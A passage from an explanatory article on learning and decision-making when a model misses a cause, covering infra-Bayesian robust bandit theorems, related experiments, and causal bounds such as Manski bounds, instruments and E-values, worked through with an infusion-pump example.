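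A critic could therefore say that infra-Bayesianism only describes a cautious attitude and has nothing to do with what is true. This caution does differ from ordinary risk aversion, because it applies only where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. An infra-Bayesian who knows that a coin is fair values a one-half chance of winning $100 at exactly $50, whereas a risk-averse person would accept less for it. Ordinary risk aversion also can't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, where each bet pays either one dollar or nothing. Someone with a single distribution prefers whichever bet they think is more likely to win, however much they dislike risk.

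The stronger reply is that the worst case provides a guaranteed minimum whenever the true distribution is in the set, which the best case or an average would not. But this reply depends on treating the set as a claim about the world, which may be true or false. If the designers keep widening a set until the high setting looks suitably dangerous, the set merely expresses their caution, and they have no reason to think it contains the true distribution. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the designers can't use it to determine which kind of set they have.

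### Someone still has to choose the sets

Like Bayesians, infra-Bayesians have to choose a prior, but they also have to choose the partial models it covers. Kosoy argues that the agent can start with many partial models, some vague and some precise, without knowing in advance which are right. If the real world fits one of them, the agent will learn this and exploit it. How quickly it can learn depends on the kind of partial models it uses.

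This requires less than realizability, since the class only needs to contain a correct partial description of the environment. But that description must also be informative. "Anything can happen" is always true, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Caution can also lower performance. In one experiment, Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent did substantially worse than Bayesian agents when the danger it guarded against was rare.

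If the pump's designers used partial models but had never thought of the second drug, they would probably allow only harm rates between 0.001 and 0.01, and their model would still be wrong in deployment. If they allowed rates up to 0.2, the partial model would be true. The high setting's lowest value would then be 1 − 50 × 0.2 = −9 days, so maximin would correctly choose the low setting. But nothing in the trial, where the harm rate was about 0.003, would have led them to allow rates that high.

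They might not need an upper limit for the high setting. If nobody is harmed at the low setting, then choosing it guarantees a value of zero, whatever the high setting does and whatever causes the harm. A partial model can contain no information about the second drug and still support a guarantee, as long as it is right about at least one action. But if contaminated tubing harms 1% of patients at the low setting, that guarantee is false too, and the hospital loses half a day per patient.

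## What has been proved and tested about infra-Bayesian learners?

If the pump's designers have a true partial model, maximin gives them a guaranteed minimum from the first patient. A learner instead starts with many partial models and has to find out by acting which of them are true. Several theorems bound how much it can lose in the process. Most concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and every round starts afresh.

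### Robust bandits

In the simplest bandit problems, each hypothesis gives each arm a single distribution over outcomes. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis is a partial model and gives each arm a credal set. An imaginary adversary picks one hypothesis as the true one and keeps it secret. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.
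3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner collects a reward, which depends in a known way on the arm and the outcome.

The adversary can make a different choice in every round and can base it on the whole history. Like the opponent in maximin, it only represents what the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

The worst-case value of an arm is its lowest expected reward under the true hypothesis, and V* is the highest worst-case value of any arm. Kosoy and Pathak define regret as

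regret = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward

The benchmark is what someone could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. Learning succeeds if regret is sublinear in the number of rounds T, meaning that regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Suppose the pump's class contains two partial models, and the low setting harms nobody in either. As before, the high setting saves a day, and harming a patient carries a penalty of 50.

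| Partial model | Harm rate at the high setting | Worst-case value of the high setting | V* | True in the trial? | True in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 to 0.01 | 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Wide | 0 to 0.2 | 1 − 50 × 0.2 = −9 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Both models are true in the trial. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against every model in its class must do about as well as the highest V* among the true ones, so it doesn't have to be as cautious as its vaguest true model. Under trial conditions, it must average at least about half a day saved per patient. In deployment, it only has to average about zero, which it can do with the low setting.

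### A weaker benchmark

Kosoy describes this notion of regret as a drawback accepted in return for making weaker assumptions. Agnostic learning compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever the environment does. If the pump's class contained only the wide model, a learner could use the low setting forever and have no regret by the new definition, even under trial conditions, where the high setting would save 0.85 days per patient.

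Appel and Kosoy defend the weaker benchmark, V*, by citing an earlier result that, in one family of multi-step decision problems, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. This result does not apply to regret against V*.

The weaker benchmark is unnecessary when the pump has only two settings. As Kosoy and Pathak note, a robust bandit with finitely many arms reduces to an ordinary adversarial bandit, where an agnostic learner does nearly as well as the best fixed arm. That arm earns at least V* per round on average. The agnostic learner's regret grows with the number of arms, so the new theory matters when there are very many, such as when the pump's rate can take any value in a range.

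Kosoy's example is a city setting its traffic lights. One road leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown. Their split between the beach and the cinema can change with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. An arm is a choice of durations for all the lights, so there are infinitely many arms. Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply because the traffic has no fixed distribution, and adversarial bandit theory doesn't apply because a small change to the lights could abruptly change where people drive. The city can still plan for the worst split. Giving one leisure road a shorter wait than the other gains nothing in the worst case, since everybody might take the slower road.

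### The linear case

Kosoy proved that regret in the traffic example is at most Õ(√T), meaning it grows no faster than the square root of T, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem covers a class of problems she calls linear imprecise bandits. Among other conditions, each hypothesis must restrict only the average outcome, and must do so through linear equations. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the average number of trips on the crossing road, and another fixes the average total of leisure trips. The pump's "0 to 0.01" is a pair of inequalities, so it doesn't fit this form directly.

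Appel and Kosoy give the form of the bound as

Õ(Z²(1/s + 1)R√(WT))

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the equations hold. R is a kind of condition number, which measures how much small errors can grow. The number of arms doesn't appear in the formula, so it can be infinite.

The quantity s is the sine of the angle at which the allowed outcomes meet the edge of the possible ones. When s is small, a learner has to estimate the hypothesis far more precisely before it can trust the worst-case value. For example, suppose an outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, the reward is the point's height, and a hypothesis fixes the point's average horizontal position. If that position is 0, the lowest possible average height is −1, and an error of 0.01 in the position changes it by only 0.00005. If the position is 0.99, the lowest height is −0.141,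 but at 0.98 it is −0.199. The same error now changes the lowest height by over a thousand times as much, because the line of allowed points meets the disc's edge at a small angle.

Kosoy also proved lower bounds in special cases, which show that some of these quantities must appear in any such guarantee. In some problems where the best arm is better than the others by a clear margin, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

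Her medical example shows what a partial model can leave out. Each month a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. Studies have established how the chance of A depends on the doses, apart from one unknown number for each patient. They have done the same for the chance of C, given whether A and B are present. Symptom B may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypotheses leave its chance unspecified. The regret bound is again Õ(√T), whatever causes B.

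But the hypotheses do specify the chance of A. If the patient were also taking a drug that changed that chance in a way the studies hadn't covered, every hypothesis could be false. The doctor needs to know that B is the symptom with unknown causes, though not what those causes are.

### Which problems can be learned

Appel and Kosoy ask more generally when a learner can achieve sublinear regret. Their answer uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and others introduced for ordinary hypotheses.

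Suppose the learner has a forecast of each action's outcome. Some models in its class give nearly the same forecasts for the actions it is likely to take, so acting would hardly help it tell them apart. The learner chooses its action, possibly at random, to limit how much it could lose if one of those models were true. The coefficient is the largest loss that remains under the best such choice. It is small if the learner can always find an action that either earns a high reward or provides useful information.

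Appel and Kosoy redefine "nearly the same" for partial models. A partial model agrees with a forecast if its credal set contains or nearly contains the forecast distribution, so a vague model agrees with many different forecasts. Appel and Kosoy also replace the sharp cutoff between near and distant models with a gradual one.

They then study how fast the coefficient shrinks as the learner requires closer agreement. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of the permitted distance, and the learner can forecast well enough, then regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below one. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of that distance, no learner can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds on regret still differ. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as the square root of the distance, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring the contribution from forecasting, and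 the lower bound grows as T^(1/2).

The forecasts come from an artificial betting market. Each partial model has a bettor who starts with some of the wealth and bets against the market's forecasts when they conflict with the model. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a model is true and the forecasts keep conflicting with it, its bettor reliably profits. But no bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so the forecasts must eventually stop conflicting with a true model.

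Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic. This bettor is necessary because a wrong forecast can be consistent with a true partial model. For example, if an arm always gives a reward of 0.8, a model under which the reward is at least 0.7 is true, but a forecast of 0.9 is also consistent with that model.

With finitely many models, the total error relative to a true model is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the model's set. For the pump's two models and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is ln 400, or about 6, however many patients follow. This is similar to the Bayesian bound of log(1/w) on excess forecasting loss, but here the true hypothesis only has to be partly specified.

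Appel and Kosoy also apply their method to repeated tasks with several steps. Each episode has H steps, there are S possible states and A possible actions, and after each action the environment may choose any distribution in a credal set for the next state and reward. Over T episodes they prove a regret bound of

Õ(H√(S³AT))

compared with the best earlier bound of

Õ(H²(SAT²)^(1/3))

The new bound grows as T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3), but it depends more strongly on the number of states. The two bounds also scale rewards differently. The new bound requires the environment to have at least one permitted way of behaving that keeps the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode at or below 1, whatever the learner does. This difference in scale accounts for one of the earlier bound's factors of H. Ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds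 S⁷A. This threshold is about 156,000 episodes with 5 states and 2 actions, and 40 million with 10 states and 4 actions. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient either, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its growth in T.

### Learning in a feasible time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for part of Kosoy's linear setting. Its regret is Õ(√T), and its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description. The regret is optimal in T up to logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, which have a known lower bound of the same order.

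The theorem requires that the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, that the reward be linear, and that each hypothesis restrict the average outcome through linear equations. The lines or planes of allowed outcomes must also stay a minimum angle away from being tangent to the ball, for the reason the disc example showed.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen so far. It chooses the arm with the best apparent worst case, counting outcomes outside the ellipsoid as less plausible, and repeats that arm until the average outcome moves far enough outside. It then stretches the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each stretch at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of T. The learner may never discover some outcomes that the true hypothesis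 allows, but it doesn't need to learn about those the adversary never uses.

A simpler version repeats each arm for a fixed number of rounds and has regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T, working from their notes. AI models also drafted the detailed proofs in the appendix, and Kosoy and Pathak revised them several times. Other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

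Small changes to the conditions make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve it in general unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, is one such change. Letting the arms form a shape with flat faces, such as a cube, or making the equations slightly more complex has the same effect.

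In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for the simplex and the cube by showing that a method for finding the best arm would also solve the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They also give an example in which learning the hypothesis is hard, but finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known. These results concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't show that a problem as small as a pump with two settings and two outcomes is hard.

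### One model still has to be true

All these theorems require the class to contain a partial model that is true of the environment. Appel and Kosoy count a model as true only if, after every possible history and for every action, the distribution of what happens next lies in the model's credal set. So partial models weaken the realizability assumption but don't remove it.

The regret bound applies only if at least one model is true, because only a true model's bettor is certain to profit from bad forecasts in the betting market. If every model is false, there may be no bettor to correct the forecasts.

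For instance, if the pump's class contained only the narrow model, a learner would have no reason to leave the high setting in deployment, and its losses there wouldn't contradict any of the theorems.

The designers could ensure that the premise is true by adding a model in which anything can happen. In that model, either setting might harm every patient, so the worst-case value is −50 days at the low setting and −49 at the high one. The guarantee would then be that the average result is not much worse than −49 days per patient.

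### Low regret can include serious harm

Even when the premise is true, sublinear regret doesn't bound a single irreversible harm. It limits an expected total, and the permitted total grows with the number of rounds. Suppose the bound for the pump were 50√T days, with constants and logarithms left out. Since a harmed patient costs 50 days, this would allow the following:

| Patients | Permitted regret, in days | Equivalent number of harmed patients | As a share of all patients |
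|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Regret per patient falls towards zero while the permitted number of harmed patients keeps rising.

A learner can also offset new harm against earlier gains. Suppose it treats 10,000 patients under trial conditions at the high setting, saving about 8,500 days, and the pump then goes into deployment. Over the whole run, only the wide model is true, so V* is zero. The learner could keep using the high setting for about 4,180 deployment patients, harming about 254 of them, before its total fell below zero. A good learner would probably switch much sooner, but low regret against V* doesn't require that.

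The learning algorithms are also less cautious than maximin suggests. They assume the worst about what each hypothesis leaves open, but when they don't know which hypothesis is true, they favour the arm with the best plausible worst case. Kosoy and Pathak call this "optimism in the face of uncertainty". It works because a learner that tries a promising arm either gets good results or gets evidence that the arm isn't good. If it considered both the narrow and wide models plausible, such a learner would start with the high setting, since its worst-case value might be 0.5, and if the narrow model were false, it would find out by harming patients.

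This way of learning is acceptable only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. It can in a bandit, where every round offers the same arms, and in Appel and Kosoy's repeated tasks, where each episode starts from the same state. Suppose instead that a learner earns 1 per round and has a button that permanently doubles this income under one hypothesis and permanently ends it under the other. Compared with the best choice, the learner loses 1 per round if it presses the button and the income ends, or if it never presses and the button would have doubled the income. No learner can have sublinear regret under both hypotheses, and even one that tosses a coin to decide has an expected regret of about half the number of rounds under either.

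### Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for small problems and compared it with Bayesian agents. They measured regret against the best policy given full knowledge of the true world, which is a stricter benchmark than V*. They first checked their agent by giving it a single a-measure, which should make it Bayesian. Its results exactly matched a Bayesian agent's in four ordinary two-armed bandits.

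Their main test is a "trap bandit" with two arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which arm is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm sometimes produces a loss of 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward, but treats whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian agents assign the risky worlds a prior probability. The greedy Bayesian agent always takes the action with the highest expected value.

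| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as one with a correct prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, hardly helps when the prior is wrong, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

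The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Pulling that arm once instead of the safe one then lowers the expected reward by 0.3 − (0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000) = 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian typically pulls it once. It has to learn which arm is trapped, and sometimes a catastrophe happens first. The misinformed Bayesian seems to keep pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe reveals the danger, which would happen within 100 rounds in about 63% of runs.

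In the mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent gives up reward for protection it rarely needs. Its regret of 39.6 is what it would lose by choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. The Bayesian loses an average of about 15 per run to catastrophes, which is still less. If we take the reported medians at face value, the cautious agent does better than a Bayesian who is nearly certain the world is safe once more than about 6% of worlds are risky. Someone who knew that share could use it as a prior, so the infra-Bayesian agent is useful to people who don't know it and might guess badly.

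Both kinds of agent had the trap among their hypotheses. Even the misinformed Bayesian gave each risky world a prior weight of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Its excess forecasting loss was therefore at most ln 200, or about 5.3, but that didn't prevent the catastrophes. The experiment tests the effect of a bad prior, not of a missing hypothesis. If both agents had considered only safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian would have had no reason for caution and would also have chosen the arm with the higher reward. The pump's designers face this problem of a missing hypothesis.

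In another test, an unknown process sets each arm's chance of paying in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian always chooses the second arm, which guarantees it at least 0.4 per round on average. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesians who are each certain of one extreme combination, some of whom choose the first arm and risk getting only 0.3. They concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm, so the comparison shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior.

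The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn in this test. If the first arm paid 0.7 in every round and the second paid 0.4, it would stay with the second and earn 0.3 less per round forever. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then change its payoffs. The agent would have no regret by the robust-bandit definition, since V* is 0.4. It could learn to do better if its class also contained narrower partial models, such as one in which the first arm always pays at least 0.6.

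The agent also faced a version of Newcomb's problem in which one box always contains $1, and the other contains $10 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the first box. When the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, taking only the second box is better, and the agent did so. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tested its decision rule but not its learning.

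Aryal and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. It covers only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. They say their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds. Their agent isn't one of the algorithms in the theorems, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the Õ(√T) bounds.

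## What can be bounded when a cause is missing from the model?

The robust bandit theorems require at least one true partial model in the class. Designers who don't know about the second drug may or may not have one, depending on how the drug affects the variables they included. Causal graphs make it easier to tell these cases apart.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph has a point for every variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The pump designers' graph has one arrow, from the setting to harm. A double-headed arrow between two variables represents a hidden common cause. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a claim that a particular influence doesn't exist.

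A structural causal model underlies the graph. It is a list of rules that compute each variable from its causes and from unrecorded influences. An intervention, written do(x), replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves the other rules unchanged. P(y | x) is how often y occurs in cases where X happened to be x, whereas P(y | do(x)) is how often y would occur if somebody set X to x in every case.

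Treatments can rank in opposite orders on these two numbers. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Age also affects recovery. With one choice of the paper's numbers, none of the oldest fifth recover, so the recorded recovery rate is 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. But if everybody got treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everybody got treatment 1.

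The pump's records could mislead in the same way. Suppose clinicians choose the setting and give half of the patients the high one. They avoid it for frail patients, who often take the second drug, so 1% of patients at the high setting take the drug, compared with 59% at the low setting. The low setting harms nobody. The recorded harm rate at the high setting is then 0.00299. If everybody had received the high setting, 30% of them would have been taking the drug, and the rate would have been 0.0607. These rates came from two different populations in the earlier example, but here they describe the same one. They differ because the first is observed among patients for whom clinicians chose the high setting, while the second would result from giving it to everybody.

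### Three ways a missing cause can act

The wide partial model, which allows harm rates from 0 to 0.2 at the high setting, stays true when more patients take the second drug. The drug isn't in the model, but it acts only on harm, which is. Let z stand for the values of a hidden cause that the setting doesn't influence. Then

P(harm | do(high)) = Σ P(z) P(harm | do(high), z)

The overall rate is an average of the rates in groups the designers can't tell apart. As long as no group's rate is above 0.2, the average isn't either, so the bound could also hold if there were a third drug or a faulty valve.

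Now suppose the designers allow only rates from 0.001 to 0.01. If a share s of patients takes the drug, the overall rate is 0.001 + 0.199s, which exceeds 0.01 once s passes 4.5%. The bound therefore holds in the trial, where s is 1%, but fails in deployment, where s is 30%. No variable in the model records s, so nothing in the model changes when the bound becomes false, and the first sign of the failure is the additional harm.

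*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates this second kind of failure with a story from colonial India. A governor offered a bounty for dead cobras. It worked for a while, but then people began to breed cobras for the money, many escaped, and the city had more of them than before. The governor's model had no variable for breeding, but he watched the number of snakes, so he learned that the model was wrong. To describe such learning, Halpern and colleagues give an agent fallback beliefs for evidence that the agent had considered impossible. The fallback models still come from a finite universe of variables that the modeller supplies. The paper also shows that re-evaluating beliefs in this way need not lead to correct ones, even after infinitely many observations.

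A third possibility is that the model has no variable for the harm itself. Suppose the high setting also damages the hearing of 5% of patients, some weeks after they go home. The pump's records count only reactions during the infusion, so the designers' claim that at most 10 patients in a thousand suffer a recorded reaction could be true while another 50 lose some of their hearing. Every number in the model is compatible with any rate of hearing loss, so the model gives only the trivial bound on that rate, from 0 to 1. Widening the range of reaction rates doesn't help, because those rates don't measure hearing loss.

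More data on the variables already in the model can't reveal this harm. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun wouldn't rise without it. The sun rises every day, so nothing contradicts the belief. The tribe could test it by skipping the ritual once, but the pump's designers could try every setting and still see nothing wrong, because nobody tests the patients' hearing.

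Knowing which outcome to study may not be enough to bound the effect on it usefully. *The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable* (2012) assumes that researchers know the outcome of interest but can observe only proxies, which are other variables related to it. In the setting it studies, the tightest possible bounds from a single proxy are 0 and 1, even when the treatment and the outcome have no hidden common cause. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) shows how to recover the effect from proxies, including biased ones, under further assumptions. Hospital records of hearing-aid prescriptions might be a proxy for hearing loss, but only someone who already suspected hearing loss would look at them.

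Researchers can at least list what their graph leaves out. *DAGWOOD*, short for *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed* (2020), does this by drawing alternatives to a causal graph. A graph with a treatment, an outcome and one recorded common cause has five alternatives. Two add another common cause, known in one case and unknown in the other. The other three either make the outcome cause the treatment or give the recorded variable a different role. The researcher has to justify treating each alternative as negligible or impossible. It is hard to see how to do this for an unknown common cause, so bounds that don't require such a justification would be useful.

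### Bounds that allow any hidden common cause

Charles Manski and James Robins derived such bounds around 1990. Imagine that every patient has a fixed answer to the question of whether the high setting would harm them. The patients whom it would harm fall into two groups, those who did receive the high setting and those who didn't:

P(harm | do(high)) = P(would be harmed, received high) + P(would be harmed, received low)

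The records give the first term. A patient who received the high setting had whatever outcome that setting produces in them, so the first term is just P(high, harm). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the consistency condition. The records contain no information about the second term, because nobody saw what the high setting would have done to patients at the low one. But the term can't be less than 0 or more than the share of patients who received the low setting. In general, for any treatment x and outcome y,

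P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, not y)

In the clinicians' records, the share of patients who received the high setting and came to harm is 0.5 × 0.00299, or about 0.0015. The share who received it and were unharmed is 0.5 × 0.99701, or about 0.4985. If everybody had received the high setting, the harm rate would have been at least 0.0015 and at most 1 − 0.4985, or 0.5015. The true rate of 0.0607 lies within these bounds, although the calculation leaves out the second drug.

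This range is an ε-contamination set with ε equal to one half, the share of patients who received the other setting. Here the records give ε, whereas the designers had to guess it when they were worried about deployment.

Tian and Pearl note that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. For example, the pump records would look the same whether the high setting would have harmed every patient at the low setting or none of them. For the same reason, a larger sample doesn't narrow the range. The width is always 1 − P(x), so the range is nearly useless for a treatment that people rarely receive. In two examples from *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026), a treatment given in 43% of cases has a range from 0.158 to 0.730, and one given in 14% has a range from 0.023 to 0.882.

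Comparing two treatments is harder still. The low setting harmed nobody in the records, so its harm rate is between 0 and 0.5. The high setting's rate minus the low setting's can be anything from −0.4985 to 0.5015, so the designers can't tell which setting is more dangerous. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, points out that such bounds are always half as wide as the range possible without data, but often include zero. The statistician William Cochran used the same idea for missing survey answers in 1953 and abandoned it because the results were so conservative.

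Applying maximin to these correct bounds leads to a bad decision. If the high setting saves a day per patient and each harmed patient counts as 50 lost days, its worst case is 1 − 50 × 0.5015, or about −24 days per patient, while the low setting's is −25. Maximin therefore selects the high setting, even though it actually loses about two days per patient and the low setting loses none.

A qualitative assumption can change this. Suppose that raising the setting never prevents harm, so anyone harmed at the low setting would also be harmed at the high one. Tian and Pearl show that the harm rate under do(low) is then at most the overall rate in the records, 0.0015. The worst case for the low setting improves from −25 days to about −0.07, and maximin gives the correct choice. But the assumption must hold for every patient, and it would be false if the low setting delivered too little of a drug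 that some patients urgently need.

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, such as a nurse's hourly adjustments to a pump. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023), which concerns computer models of real processes, uses a version of Manski's bounds for such sequences. These bounds hold under any hidden confounding, meaning any influence of unrecorded common causes on treatment and outcome. But they cover only the average result for patients who looked alike at the start. In general, the records can't provide similar bounds for patients whose blood pressure would fall in the second hour of a given plan.

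### What an instrument adds

An instrument is a variable that changes which treatment people receive, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a computer tosses a fair coin for each patient and recommends the high setting on heads and the low one on tails, but clinicians can overrule the recommendation. After heads, 70% of patients receive the high setting, and after tails 30% do, so half receive it overall. In both groups, the high setting harms a fraction 0.00299 of the patients who receive it.

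Because the toss is random, the patients in the heads and tails groups are alike, and the harm rate under do(high) is the same for both groups. The designers can therefore calculate bounds for each group and keep only the values that both allow. The heads group gives tighter bounds because 70% of its patients received the high setting. Its bounds are 0.7 × 0.00299 = 0.0021 and 1 − 0.7 × 0.99701 = 0.302.

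Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found the narrowest possible bounds for such problems in the 1990s. Their method sorts people into types by which treatment each person would take after each toss and how each treatment would affect them. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a quantity under linear constraints, then finds the mixtures of types that match the records and give the highest and lowest effects. This can give narrower bounds than treating the groups separately, but not in this example.

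The table shows how the range for the pump's harm rate depends on what the designers are willing to assume:

| Assumption about these patients | If everybody received the high setting | If everybody received the low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about hidden causes | 0.0015 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Raising the setting never prevents harm | 0.0015 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.0015 |
| The coin toss is a valid instrument | 0.0021 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |
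| The toss is valid and clinicians always obey it | 0.0607 | 0 |

The last row describes a perfectly executed randomised trial with a very large sample.

Using an instrument means assuming that certain arrows are absent from the graph. For example, if recommending the high setting makes nurses watch a patient more closely, the coin toss affects harm by a second route and the bounds can be wrong. If the bounds from the two groups don't overlap, the instrument is invalid, but it may be invalid even if they do. So the designers can leave causes of both the setting and harm out of the model, but they can't leave out an effect of the coin toss.

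### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Worst-case bounds allow hidden causes of unlimited strength. Sensitivity analysis instead studies how an estimated effect would change if there were hidden confounders of various strengths, according to the survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026). The statistician Paul Rosenbaum measured this strength by a number Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which two patients who look the same in the records may differ in their odds of receiving the treatment.

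Suppose researchers match each patient at the high setting with a similar one at the low setting and find 20 pairs in which exactly one patient was harmed. In 15 of them, the harmed patient was at the high setting. If the settings were equally safe and clinicians had in effect assigned them at random, the chance of 15 or more would be about 2%. If Γ is 1.5, a patient who would have been harmed at either setting could have had up to a 60% chance of being the one at the high setting. The chance of 15 or more could then be as high as 13%, so a fairly weak hidden cause could explain the result.

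The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, summarises this kind of reasoning in one number. Suppose a hidden cause is up to a times as common among treated people as among untreated ones, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by up to b. Confounding can then inflate the ratio of the two groups' risks by at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

If an observed risk ratio RR is due entirely to confounding, this expression must be at least RR. Setting a and b equal and solving for them gives the formula that appears in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*:

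E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. A hidden cause could explain away the whole association if both a and b were 5.4, but not if both were lower. One can be lower if the other is high enough. For example, a drug that multiplied the risk by 200 would need to be only about three times as common among treated patients.

For the pump, the main worry is that a hidden cause conceals a danger, rather than creating the appearance of one. A similar calculation covers this case. Suppose the high setting would have harmed the low-setting patients at k times the rate at which it harmed the high-setting patients. The harm rate under do(high) is then 0.5 × 0.00299 × (1 + k), which is at most 0.01 if k is no more than about 5.7. In the example, k is about 40, because 59% of the low-setting patients take the second drug.

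The designers can't find the value of k in their records, so they have to judge whether 5.7 is large. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers discuss which specific unmeasured causes might exist and compare the E-value with the effects of measured causes. Both steps are sensible, but they work best for hidden causes that resemble known ones. If age is the strongest risk factor on record and doubles the risk of harm, a factor of 5.7 looks safe, but the designers don't know about a drug that multiplies the risk by 200. The analysis does show them how large an effect they are ruling out, which a single estimate of 0.00299 would not.

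### What the bounds take for granted

The worst-case bounds allow any hidden common cause, but they depend on other assumptions. One is the consistency condition, which requires a well-defined treatment. If "high" means 8 millilitres an hour on one ward and 12 on another, do(high) doesn't describe a single action. The records reflect the mixture of rates that clinicians used, so they can't bound the harm from running every pump at 12.

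The bounds also require no interference, meaning that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose patients at the high setting do well partly because nurses watch them closely, but the nurses can watch only half the ward. If everybody received the high setting, some patients who were unharmed in the records might be harmed. The fraction of patients who received the high setting safely, 0.4985, would then no longer limit the harm rate, and the upper bound would rise to 1.

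The bounds also apply only to the population that produced the records. In another hospital where nobody takes the second drug, the harm rate under do(high) is 0.001, which is below the lower bound of 0.0015. Overestimating the risk is harmless here, but the bounds can also underestimate it. Suppose the original trial gave all its patients the high setting. The worst-case range then has zero width because no patient received anything else, and the harm rate for those patients is exactly 0.00299, apart from sampling error. No hidden common cause can affect this result, but the rate in deployment is 0.0607 because far more patients there take the second drug.

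The methods can't prevent this, because the missing cause makes the new patients different from the old ones rather than biasing the comparison within the trial. The known term in the derivation, P(high, harm), describes the patients in the records, and using it in a claim about other patients needs separate justification. Tian and Pearl note that their inequalities can serve as a check. If everyone accepts that the treatment never prevents harm, but experimental results violate the bounds from a set of records, then the people in the experiment came from a different population than the one in the records. The check can't be used until there are data from both groups.

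### Carrying results to a new population

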